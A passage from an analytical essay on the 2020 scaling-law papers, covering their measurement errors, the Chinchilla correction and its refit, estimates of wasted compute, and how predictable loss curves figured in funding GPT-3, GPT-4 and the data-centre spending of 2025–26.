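Here N excludes the embeddings. When N is 10 million, including them doubles the total. At 1.5 billion they add under 4%, and at GPT-3's size less than 0.2%. Leaving them out makes little difference for a very large model but distorts comparisons among the small models that researchers use to derive the rule. To test this, Pearce and Song used Hoffmann and colleagues' equation to simulate 20 models in the January paper's size range, leaving out the embeddings. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They then trained five real models, all with fewer than 5 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter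 and 0.74 when they excluded the embeddings.

Both teams are largely objecting to the same omission, because the embedding table in the January models seems to have doubled as the output layer. They disagree about how much that omission explains. Porian and colleagues have better evidence on this question, since they ran many more experiments on much larger models and could measure the warm-up and batch-size effects separately. Pearce and Song also found that the learning-rate schedule made little difference. In their tests, switching to Chinchilla's method of separate schedules raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' account implies it should have fallen.

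Leaving embedding parameters out of their count of model size helped Kaplan and colleagues describe their data more cleanly, but it led to worse advice on how to train models. Porian and colleagues' corrections lowered the loss of small models considerably and that of larger ones only slightly, so the error was in the small training runs. Extending the resulting trend to compute budgets thousands of times larger magnified that error.

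The fixed warm-up and the way of counting compute that biased the January paper's curve were choices, and the paper's own graphs show many of the best runs ending before the warm-up finished or shortly after. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), a blog post that checks the viral Chinese account against the research, is therefore too generous in concluding that any team working under the conditions of 2020 would have drawn the same curve. Still, the error was hard to spot, and according to the press account, Almeida admits that he missed it while working at OpenAI.

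Chinchilla's analysis also contained a mistake. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research organisation Epoch AI, reconstructed Hoffmann and colleagues' data and repeated the third method, the fitted equation. They could not match the published constants, and the stated uncertainty was so small that justifying it would have required about 600,000 training runs. The mistake arose because Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up, which made the values so small that the fitting program stopped too early.

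This error mattered less because the other two methods did not depend on it. At Chinchilla's own budget of 5.88 × 10^23 operations, the original constants imply an optimum of about 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or 59 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants imply 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to the model DeepMind built. The correction brought the third method into line with the others. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports a further test in which researchers deliberately distorted the fitted constants. The main results held under sizeable distortions, although certain systematic errors could make the best number of tokens per parameter change with scale.

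Researchers are still revising the form of the equation. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's separate exponents with the January paper's way of linking parameters and data. On one large set of training runs, the combined equation had about two-thirds less error than Chinchilla's in predicting larger models, but it was only slightly better for the most distant predictions.

### How much compute the error wasted

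With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, Hoffmann and colleagues' equation can estimate how much compute each oversized model needed for the loss it reached, had its developer divided the budget well:

| Model | Compute used (operations) | Compute a balanced run would need | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 61% |
| Jurassic-1 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 60% |
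| Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 50% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 34% |

The estimates are rough, because the constants come from DeepMind's text and models and the other developers used their own. If they are right, a little over half of the compute in these four runs was wasted. Megatron-Turing NLG was trained with nearly three times as much compute as GPT-3. By the same estimates, OpenAI could have reached a slightly lower loss than Megatron-Turing NLG's with the compute it used for GPT-3, by training a smaller model on more text.

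That is a large waste, though much smaller than the viral account suggests. Wallstreetcn claims that efficient AI could have arrived two years earlier. If compute for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate, the losses in the table equal four to nine months of growth.

If developers had carried on as they did before the 2020 advice, they would have wasted compute in the opposite way, by training models that were too small for too long. RoBERTa-Large, for example, has 355 million parameters, but the corrected equation gives an optimum of about 6 billion for a similar compute budget. Even the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 was too small for the compute it received. The January rule rightly pushed developers towards larger models at modest budgets, but it pushed them too far at the largest ones. Its net effect on efficiency could therefore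 have been positive in 2020 and negative by late 2021, when budgets had grown.

Following the rule exactly wastes more compute as scale increases. By the corrected equation, a developer following it would use 1.8 times the necessary compute at a tenth of GPT-3's compute budget, 2.9 times at GPT-3's budget and 5.4 times at ten times that budget. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence on scale, and they treat the switch from the January rule to Chinchilla's as an advance whose value grows with scale. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the change from LSTMs to Transformers.

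Part of that second gain came from undoing the 2020 papers' own mistake. Anyone who counts the correction as progress when estimating the papers' side effect on capability should also count the original error as a loss. Otherwise, the same research gets credit for both a problem and its solution. But the Chinchilla study's question also came from the January paper, and it is hard to say when anyone would otherwise have asked it.

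The error probably sped up the growth of hardware in one respect. Oversized models gave laboratories a reason to develop software and networks for splitting a model across many machines, as Kaplan and colleagues had recommended. They could then use the same tools for later models. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to hold the parameters and the optimiser's records. A model with 530 billion parameters therefore needs about 8.5 terabytes, which would fill more than a hundred of the largest Nvidia chips of the time, whereas a model of Chinchilla's size needs about 14 chips.

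However, the faulty split did not by itself require anyone to buy more computing power, because a given compute budget takes the same number of chip-hours whether it goes into parameters or data. The forecast of falling loss justified larger budgets, and it did not depend on the split (the next section covers the money). Larger models also need more computation to run. GPT-3 needs over three times as much per token as the 51-billion-parameter model that Chinchilla's rule gives, which would have made any service built on it slower or more expensive. The mistaken split more likely held capabilities back in 2020 and 2021 than advanced them. After the correction, laboratories could train better models on the machines they already had.

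### Training small models past the optimum

Chinchilla's rule was not the standard for long, because it minimises only the cost of training. A company also pays each time someone uses its model. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a popular model can use more compute in use than it did in training. As *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* recounts, Sardana and colleagues later added expected use to the calculation and found that the best choice shifts to smaller models trained for longer.

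Meta took this a long way with Llama 3 in 2024, training the 8-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, more than 90 times Chinchilla's ratio. The corrected equation predicts that a model with 34 billion parameters, trained on 640 billion tokens, would reach the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute. But the larger model would need over four times as many operations to process each token, so Meta's extra training pays for itself once users have put about 11 trillion tokens through the smaller one. This estimate is rough because 1,900 tokens per parameter is far outside the range of the experiments behind the equation, and an operation does not cost exactly the same in use as in training.

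Developers have moved back towards the token-to-parameter ratios common before 2020, but for a different reason. RoBERTa-Large processed thousands of tokens per parameter because its developers trained it for a very long time on a limited collection of text. Meta spent more on training Llama 3 to get a model that is cheap to use.

Small models have also improved for reasons unrelated to the ratio. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a blog post on the work of the researcher Sara Hooker, gives two examples. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. Longer training explains part of this, but the newer models also benefit from better data and methods. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* cites an estimate by researchers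 at Tsinghua University that the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves about every three and a half months. That rate describes recent openly available models and cannot continue indefinitely. Experiments suggest that a language model stores about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so one with 8 billion parameters could hold about two gigabytes.

Laboratories now vary the ratio of training tokens to parameters according to a model's purpose. They can use the compute-optimal ratio for an experiment, or for a large model whose outputs will be used to train smaller ones, and train a model meant for heavy use on far more tokens than that ratio calls for. Outsiders mostly don't know how laboratories divide compute for their most capable systems, because the leading companies stopped publishing parameter and token counts soon after Chinchilla appeared.

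## How predictable returns helped pay for larger training runs

In 2012 a graduate student trained AlexNet, one of the larger AI models of its day, on a desktop computer with two graphics chips, for a few thousand dollars. A researcher can try almost any idea at that price. GPT-3 cost several million dollars to train, and someone had to approve the spending before anyone knew what the model could do.

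Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, cite both costs and argue that scaling laws make the larger kind of spending easier to justify. They wrote the paper at Anthropic, and six of them (Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei, Brown, Henighan and Mann) had co-written one or both of the 2020 papers. They say that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in larger models because a developer can work out the cost and approximate result of a large run beforehand. With a scaling law, "a predictable amount can be invested for a relatively predictable return", whereas speculative research usually needs an open-ended sum for an uncertain return.

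Several of these authors had helped to build GPT-3, so they were well placed to know. But they present the claim as their belief, support it with a general argument and one small experiment, and cite no record of any funding decision.

### From cheap runs to an expensive one

The argument has six steps. The figures below come from applying the January 2020 equations to a training run of GPT-3's size. They assume that each chip performs 25 trillion operations a second and rents for $1.50 an hour.

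1. Train a range of small models and fit a curve to their losses. A standard run with the January paper's largest model took about 14 petaflop/s-days, or roughly $20,000 at these prices.
2. Extend the curve to the budget under discussion. GPT-3's run counts as about 1,820 petaflop/s-days of minimum compute, the measure that the January equation uses. At that level the equation gives a loss of about 1.83, compared with 2.66 at 1 petaflop/s-day. The probability a model typically gives to the right token rises from 1 in 14 to 1 in 6.
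3. Price the large run. GPT-3's 3.15 × 10^23 operations take 3.5 million chip-hours, which comes to about $5 million.
4. Compare that cost with what the better model should be worth.
5. Commit the money and train the model, checking its loss against the forecast.
6. If the result lands near the curve, use it to argue for a larger run.

In the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the trend described in January 2020 had continued over two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. Anyone proposing the next training run could then point to a forecast that had already come true once.

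The curve also lowers the technical risk of a run. Nick Joseph, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its pre-training (the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text), told the careers charity 80,000 Hours in 2024 that scaling is easy to get wrong. If a team makes a mistake, extra compute stops producing better models, and it is hard to tell the mistake from a real limit. A fitted curve gives the team a loss that the run should reach. Ganguli and colleagues describe this as one use of scaling laws. When a bigger model does no better than a smaller one, developers look for faults that appear only at scale, such as rounding errors, bad data or failing hardware.

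Developers can also use the curves to decide what their staff should work on. If a change to the network helps small models but not large ones, they can drop it and work on scaling instead. If a change helps as much as making the model 10% larger, they can choose the cheaper option. They then judge every other idea by comparing it with scaling. Ganguli and colleagues describe the result as a move from "artisanal trial-and-error" to something closer to engineering.

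### The gap between loss and commercial value

Comparing cost with benefit is the weakest step, because the curve predicts loss and customers don't pay for lower loss itself. Ganguli and colleagues say that a developer can calculate the return on a run only if some economically valuable output improves smoothly as the loss falls. They think this often holds on average, since models with lower loss tend to do better across many tasks. For example, a search company earns money from many queries, so it can expect a better model to help overall without knowing which queries will benefit.

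They tried the calculation on film recommendations, using MovieLens, a collection of a million ratings in which about 6,000 people scored about 4,000 films from 1 to 5. The researchers gave language models of different sizes a person's age, gender, occupation and some past ratings, and had them predict that person's score for another film. The typical error fell smoothly with model size, from 1.06 for the smallest to 0.94 for the largest. Predicting each film's average score gives an error of 0.98, so the largest model had learned something about individual tastes. The best specialised system had an error of 0.82.

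Ganguli and colleagues extended the line and found that a language model would match that system at 800 trillion parameters. That is more than 4,500 times the size of GPT-3, and by Chinchilla's rule training it would take over 200 million times GPT-3's compute. This forecast is a reason against spending the money. They note that a different experiment, such as one with a model trained specifically to recommend films, might have justified the expense. Either way, a company needs a curve for the product's performance as well as one for loss, and for most products nobody had a performance curve.

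Individual skills can also improve abruptly, which makes such forecasts unreliable. Google's code-writing models had barely improved as they grew roughly a hundredfold. Then, when the number of parameters rose from 68 to 138 billion, the share of their programs that solved the set problem rose from 6% to 13%. A company that valued the largest model by extrapolating from the smaller ones would have undervalued it, but a company could also overpay by expecting a skill that never appears.

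Even a perfect forecast of the next run's value might show that it isn't worth funding. Each equal reduction in loss costs far more than the one before it, so it must also be worth far more to justify the expense. That may be true if the later improvements are the ones that let a model do paid work, but it depends on the market and can't be determined by fitting curves to small models.

Ganguli and colleagues say that, besides the economic motive, developers also build large models because researchers want to study them, and because a record-breaking model attracts recruits and helps sell a company's other services. Those motives would exist without any scaling law, which makes it harder to infer a laboratory's reasons from its behaviour.

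### Microsoft's billion and the decision to train GPT-3

Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI came too early for either paper to have caused it. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI, that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, already supported a deal in spring 2019. Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, was the holdout. OpenAI's systems for playing the video game Dota 2 and controlling a robotic hand had not impressed him, and he wanted a model that could read books, grasp scientific ideas and answer questions about what it had read.

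In April 2019 a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle and showed Gates an enlarged GPT-2. It was far from understanding science, but it could do some basic summarising and answer questions to a limited extent. Hao writes that this persuaded Gates just enough for the deal to go through. Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment in July, six months before the January 2020 paper.

Scott also had a competitive reason. In an email to Nadella and Gates that June, he warned that Microsoft was several years behind its rivals in the scale of its machine learning. The email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Kaplan's team was running its experiments during 2019, so OpenAI may have mentioned early results in the talks. But in Hao's account, a working model persuaded Gates, and the published papers played no part.

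The investment brought OpenAI a new Microsoft supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia V100s, then the most powerful chips for training neural networks. At the time, people in the field considered a model large if it trained on a few dozen chips. Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 to train one language model. At the speed assumed above, the full machine could train GPT-3 in about two weeks.

Many of OpenAI's researchers doubted that the plan would work, and some argued that growing in smaller steps would be more scientific. According to Hao, Amodei had allies at the top whose reasons differed from one another. Sutskever wanted to see how far Transformers would scale. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wanted to keep raising the company's profile, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted to take the biggest swing available. (Amodei's own case for scaling quickly belongs with the question of motive.)

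In his interview, Joseph gave the most direct statement that scaling laws influenced the decision to train GPT-3, saying that early work by Anthropic's founders "somewhat led to GPT-3". He said results from small models up to GPT-2 suggested that more compute would improve models predictably, which "sort of enabled the confidence" to train a model that was expensive for its time. He also described the training run as a way to verify that hypothesis.

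Joseph's account may be secondhand, since he worked on code models at OpenAI and did not co-author the GPT-3 paper. He also hedges both halves of the claim, and he co-founded a company that takes pride in this history. Still, his account fits the GPT-3 paper, which cites the scaling analysis as its reason for training a very large model on relatively few tokens.

The scaling results most likely strengthened a decision that several leaders already favoured. Microsoft had agreed to provide the machine, but OpenAI still had to decide whether to use it for weeks on a single model when many of the staff expected to be disappointed. A forecast could ease that doubt, though OpenAI was relying on its internal results rather than the published paper.

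### How rivals responded to GPT-3

In June 2020 OpenAI launched an API for GPT-3, a paid service that let outside developers' software send text to the model and receive its output. Hao credits the launch with raising interest in large language models across the industry.

Ganguli and colleagues compiled a timeline of the models on GPT-3's scale, with 100 to 530 billion parameters, that developers had disclosed since GPT-3. The announcements were clustered about a year after GPT-3. Besides Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG, the timeline includes FLAN and LaMDA from Google, HyperCLOVA from the South Korean company Naver, and three Chinese models: Ernie 3.0 Titan from Baidu, PanGu from Huawei and Yuan 1.0 from Inspur. It omits models that use only part of the network for each token, so the total number of large models was higher.

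A company might need about a year to gather the staff, text and chips for such a project, so the timing suggests that GPT-3 prompted these projects. But the timeline can't separate the model's effect from that of the January paper. Competitors also didn't need the January paper to see the trend, because the GPT-3 paper included its own curve. Ganguli and colleagues conclude more modestly that the economic incentives to build these models and the prestige in announcing them must both be strong.

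Hao's reporting shows what happened inside some of these companies:

- At Google, researchers were shocked that OpenAI had beaten them with the Transformer, which Google had invented. Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its scattered compute and train one giant model, but the company's leaders did not take up the plan.
- At DeepMind, GPT-3 persuaded the laboratory to put more resources into language models. Geoffrey Irving had already argued for this. He had been a research lead on safety at OpenAI, and shortly after joining DeepMind in October 2019 he circulated a memo, brought with him from OpenAI, on the benefits of scaling language models and on the "pure language" hypothesis, the idea that language alone could be enough to produce general intelligence.
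- At Meta, then still called Facebook, researchers asked for similar resources and met with little interest from above, so they assembled compute on their own initiative. Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist, disliked pure scaling and thought it would soon reach its limits.
- In China, large technology companies added big language models to their existing research without giving up anything else for them.

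Irving's memo makes it harder to trace DeepMind's interest in scaling to the published papers. If he wrote and circulated it as early as Hao implies, DeepMind, OpenAI's main rival, heard the case for scaling from a new employee around or before the time the January paper appeared. Even so, DeepMind acted on it only after seeing GPT-3.

Chief executives did not reorganise their companies around scaling, which is what Hao's evidence concerns, but they did let their research divisions build very large models. In April 2022 Google presented PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. Training it took about eight times GPT-3's compute, more than any earlier published language model had used. A month later Meta released OPT, which matched GPT-3 in size.

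Price partly explains the difference. Copying GPT-3 cost several million dollars, a modest research expense for Google or Huawei, which a research director could justify by pointing to what OpenAI had done. The scaling papers preceded these projects and helped engineers decide how large to make their models, but there is little evidence that they caused any rival to start one, while GPT-3's role is well documented.

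### GPT-4's predicted loss

GPT-4, OpenAI's next large model, is a better candidate for a run that needed a forecast. Altman later said that it had cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT showed that such a model could find a mass market, so the company committed the money with only modest evidence of demand.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in March 2023, describes how the company predicted the model's final loss. Its researchers trained smaller models by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They measured the loss on OpenAI's own internal code, which was not in the training data, and fitted this equation:

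Loss = a × C^b + c

Here C is training compute, b is a negative exponent, and c is the irreducible loss. The report credits the added constant to Henighan and colleagues, so this is a direct use of their October 2020 paper. The fitted curve predicted GPT-4's final loss very accurately. If the full run cost $100 million, the most expensive pilot run would have cost about $10,000, assuming cost scales with compute.

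The researchers also tried to predict something closer to a useful skill, how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Their predictions, extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, were close for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. Other abilities remained hard to predict. One test checked whether a model judges a bet by its outcome instead of its odds. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

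GPT-4 is the best-documented case of the method working on an expensive model. The forecasts covered coding performance as well as loss, which ties them a little more closely to commercial value, since people pay for working code. The case is weaker evidence about the decision to spend, because OpenAI made the loss prediction shortly after the run had started, too late for it to have secured approval. According to the GPT-4 Technical Report, OpenAI wanted predictable scaling mainly because repeated full-size trials to tune the settings are impractical for a run this large. The 2020 method clearly supported GPT-4's engineering and may well have supported its funding, but the report doesn't describe how OpenAI made the funding decision.

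### The response to ChatGPT

OpenAI made ChatGPT by further training a model from its GPT-3.5 series, partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve it. The underlying model had been ready since early 2022. A free and easy way to talk to it was new to the public, and no scaling law had forecast how many people would want that.

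The response to ChatGPT was much larger than the response to GPT-3. Google's leaders declared a "code red", a business emergency, and later merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg, who according to Hao deeply regretted sitting out the trend, put Meta's full resources behind generative AI. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI, which the press reported as $10 billion.

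Chinese companies and investors also began to fund very large models eagerly once they saw they might earn the money back. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that before ChatGPT, no team in China, however talented, could have raised even $1 billion for a technology without clearly explaining what it would be and what it was for. Hao concludes that much the same was true of Silicon Valley outside OpenAI.

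Joseph gave a similar account to 80,000 Hours. He said that before ChatGPT, many researchers felt the technology was powerful, but the world had not caught on and commercial pressure was much lower than it became afterwards.

For these decisions the scaling papers merely came first. By November 2022 the January paper had been public for almost three years, and the boards of Google and Meta had not acted on it. ChatGPT supplied the figure missing from the comparison of cost and benefit, which was some indication of what customers would use. Once companies had that, the forecast became more useful to them, because it gave them grounds to think that a product people already liked would improve with spending. (Whether ChatGPT, or something like it, would have existed without the papers is a separate matter, and the next section takes it up.)

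### Capital spending in 2025 and 2026

Since then most of the money has gone into data centres. Capital expenditure is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks it for the four largest American builders, whose plans for 2026 grew during the year:

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
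|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. At that rate, they spend as much as Microsoft's 2019 investment about every eleven hours. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in the *New York Times* in August 2026 that Goldman Sachs puts the total, including Oracle, at roughly $400 billion for 2025 and $750 billion for 2026. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.16 trillion for 2027.

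Only part of this spending pays for training. Satariano and colleagues put the cost of a leading model's training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, and they report that inference, or answering users' queries, increasingly drives the need for data centres. The 2020 equations cover pre-training, which Joseph said in 2024 had historically taken perhaps 99% of a model's training compute in many cases. They do not predict how many people will use the model afterwards.

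Satariano and colleagues attribute the boom to belief in the "Scaling Laws", which they define as the idea that AI can take on more human responsibilities and harder problems as developers give it more data and computing power. That claim is much broader than the one Kaplan and colleagues made, because their equations predict a model's loss, not what it can do. By 2026 the phrase had come to mean general confidence in scale.

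People who run AI laboratories cite predictable returns as a reason to spend. In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that a developer can apparently spend any amount of money and get continuous, predictable gains, and that the scaling laws predicting this are accurate over many orders of magnitude. Amodei told the *Financial Times* in 2026 that "we don't see anything slowing down", as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*. Both men were leading companies that needed to raise very large sums, so their statements show how they argued for the money, but not necessarily what persuaded investors.

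Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, gave Satariano and colleagues a reason that also depends on scale. He said that larger systems develop capabilities that smaller ones did not have, and that Google wants to bring them to hundreds of millions or billions of users. The first point is close to the opposite of de-risking, because Dean counts abilities that a smooth loss curve does not predict as a reason to build.

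The executives who answer to shareholders talk mostly about sales. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, had explained a larger budget by citing unprecedented demand for AI computing from inside and outside the company. She said that strong results "reinforce our conviction" to invest. Google Cloud's revenue had grown by 63% in a year, and its customers had signed up for $462 billion of future business. In autumn 2025, Nadella explained Microsoft's rising investment by pointing to the "massive opportunity ahead" (Fortune, 2025).

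Competition also matters. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford University, told Satariano and colleagues that the companies are in an arms race and would be "acknowledging defeat" if they did not invest. A company in that position might keep building even if it expected a poor return.

Anthropic's accounts show how heavily one group of the 2020 authors has since invested in scaling. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public, made the company's finances public. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025 and almost $9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, while its revenue in that half-year was $16.3 billion.

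The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI over terms that run into 2029. Once all the capacity is available, the SpaceXAI agreements alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month. At that rate, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI more in eleven weeks than it spent on all its computing in 2025.

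Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $141 billion raised since its founding. The company can meet these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing very quickly. Mowshowitz reads the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI systems to speed up the development of better ones. If he is right, Anthropic is counting on more than the steady returns that scaling laws predict.

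The 2020 papers therefore give some indirect support to the spending of 2025 and 2026. They are a source of the idea that more compute reliably produces a better model, which laboratory leaders repeat when they ask for money. Alphabet and Microsoft, however, justify the spending to their investors by pointing to customers and revenue that did not exist in January 2020.

Those investors have begun to question the return. In July 2026 Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% in a day after it raised its spending plan and reported negative free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital expenditure. Fortune (2026) noted that this was a first since Alphabet went public in 2004. In the third quarter Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had a combined negative free cash flow of about $45 billion, compared with a surplus of $36 billion a year earlier. After those results the four big builders lost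 almost $900 billion in market value, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Of the four, only Microsoft still had positive free cash flow. Alphabet's managers admitted that AI-written answers and the Gemini chatbot do not yet bring in as much advertising revenue as ordinary search links.

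## How much of the change was due to the papers

OpenAI's scaling research came before GPT-3, the models that copied it and the current boom in data centres, but that order alone doesn't show how much of what followed was due to the papers. Their counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. "Without them" can mean at least three things, and each gives a different answer.

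### Three alternatives to what happened

If OpenAI had never done the research, it would still have had GPT-2, access to Microsoft's 10,000 chips and several leaders who wanted to build something very large, but it would have had no forecast with which to answer the researchers on its own staff who doubted the plan. GPT-3 might then have come later or been smaller, and since rivals reacted mainly to GPT-3, their projects would probably have been delayed too. The papers' effect could be largest under this alternative.

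If OpenAI had instead done the research and used it but kept both papers private, GPT-3 would still have arrived on schedule, and only outsiders would have missed the findings. They might have learned of the trend soon anyway, because the GPT-3 paper, published only four months after the January paper, included its own curve of loss against compute. To hide the trend, OpenAI would have had to cut that curve as well. Even then, the API would have shown customers what a very large model could do.

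OpenAI could have withheld only the rule for dividing a compute budget. The forecast would still have been public, so the argument for larger budgets would have been just as strong. Rivals would have lost only the advice on model size, which they followed loosely and which was wrong at the budgets of 2021. Leaving it out would probably have changed little and might have led to slightly better models. But DeepMind's Chinchilla study re-examined that rule, and might have come later if the rule had not been published.

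### Scaling laws published before 2020

How much difference the 2020 papers made also depends on what was already known. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured how error falls as training data grows. They took leading models from machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They divided each training set into portions that roughly doubled in size, starting in some cases from a thousandth of the whole or less, and searched for the best model at each size. The experiments used about 50 years of time on graphics chips.

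Error followed a power law in every field, but the slopes differed widely:

| Task | What the researchers measured | Exponent | Effect of doubling the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.066 | 4.5% lower |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.094 | 6% lower |
| Translating German into English | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 8.5% lower |
| Recognising speech | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 19% lower |
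| Classifying images | Wrong first guesses | 0.309 | 19% lower |

A better network design lowered the whole curve but left its slope unchanged. Hestness and colleagues therefore presented scaling as a "lower-risk complement" to the search for new designs, which in their view often depended on "unreliable epiphany". They pointed out that developers could use the curves to estimate how much computing power a target accuracy would take, and chip designers could use them to estimate what faster hardware would be worth. They also treated departures from the trend as a sign that a model needed retuning. For their word models, larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap. Most of the argument that scaling laws make investment less risky was thus in print two years before OpenAI's first paper on them.

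The Baidu team also found that the best size for its simpler word models grew as the amount of data to the power 0.69. If compute (C) is proportional to size times data, and the number of passes over the data stays fixed, then parameters grow as C^0.41 and data as C^0.59. These exponents are closer to Chinchilla's even split than the January paper's 0.73 and 0.27 are. The closeness is partly luck, because the team was looking for the best model for a given amount of text, not trying to save compute.

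In September 2019 a group based mostly at MIT combined model size and data in a single equation. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, trained image classifiers on six datasets and language models on three. For each dataset they tried 42 to 49 combinations of model size and data. The core of their equation is:

Error = a / n^α + b / m^β + c

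Here n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters, and c is the irreducible error. (The full version also covers models so small that they do no better than guessing.) DeepMind used the same form in the Chinchilla study two and a half years later.

Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the equation to models with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and an eighth of the data, then used it to predict the error of the larger ones. The predictions were off by an average of 4.5% for ImageNet, a standard collection of images, and 0.5% for WikiText-103, a collection of 100 million words.

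They even sketched a rule for spending compute. If the cost of training is proportional to m × n, the cheapest way to reach a given error satisfies this condition:

α × a / n^α = β × b / m^β

The split between model size and data is right when making the model 1% larger would reduce the error by as much as adding 1% more data. This condition, with the January paper's exponents, gives the split of 0.56 to 0.44 that Zhao later derived. Rosenfeld's team never worked out the numbers for a large language model, but a reader with suitable data could have done so before OpenAI published anything on scaling laws.

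### What OpenAI added

The most obvious thing OpenAI added was scale. Its largest language model had 1.5 billion parameters, about 37 times as many as the 41 million in Rosenfeld's largest, and it used about 160 times as many words. A trend that holds over a wider range is a better basis for a forecast, but academic groups could rarely afford experiments over such a wide range. Even Baidu's team ran out of chip memory on its largest datasets, and its longest runs took six weeks.

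Kaplan and colleagues also fitted loss directly against training compute, which neither the Baidu nor the MIT group had done. This matters for investment because laboratories pay for compute. They described how loss falls during a training run, which let them ask when to stop. They also concentrated on the Transformer, the design that later laboratories used, whereas Baidu's language models used older designs and the MIT group tested one kind of Transformer alongside an older network.

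OpenAI and Rosenfeld's group can fairly be said to have discovered how loss depends on model size and data at nearly the same time. In a footnote, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI say that a paper with similar predictions, apparently by Rosenfeld's group, appeared after they had completed their work. Rosenfeld writes in his later thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), that OpenAI followed with "very similar results" for language at a much larger scale. The two accounts are consistent if OpenAI completed its work first but published it after Rosenfeld's group.

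Baidu is a weaker example of independent discovery, because its people overlapped with OpenAI's. Amodei had worked on speech recognition at Baidu, and Hestness and colleagues, in their 2017 study, cite his 2016 paper Deep Speech 2 as showing that errors fell as a power law with more data. Gregory Diamos worked on both Deep Speech 2 and the 2017 study. Heewoo Jun, who also worked on the 2017 study, later co-wrote OpenAI's October 2020 paper. Several publications on scaling therefore came from one loose circle of researchers, and counting each as a separate discovery would exaggerate how close the rest of the field was to the same finding.

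The closest earlier work that Kaplan's team mentions for its advice on compute is a 2019 paper by Komatsuzaki, in which they see "some parallels" with their own findings. They report closer agreement with earlier work for their equation for model size and data. So the general pattern was already public, but the forecast for compute at large scale was much more OpenAI's own.

### Belief in scale before the papers

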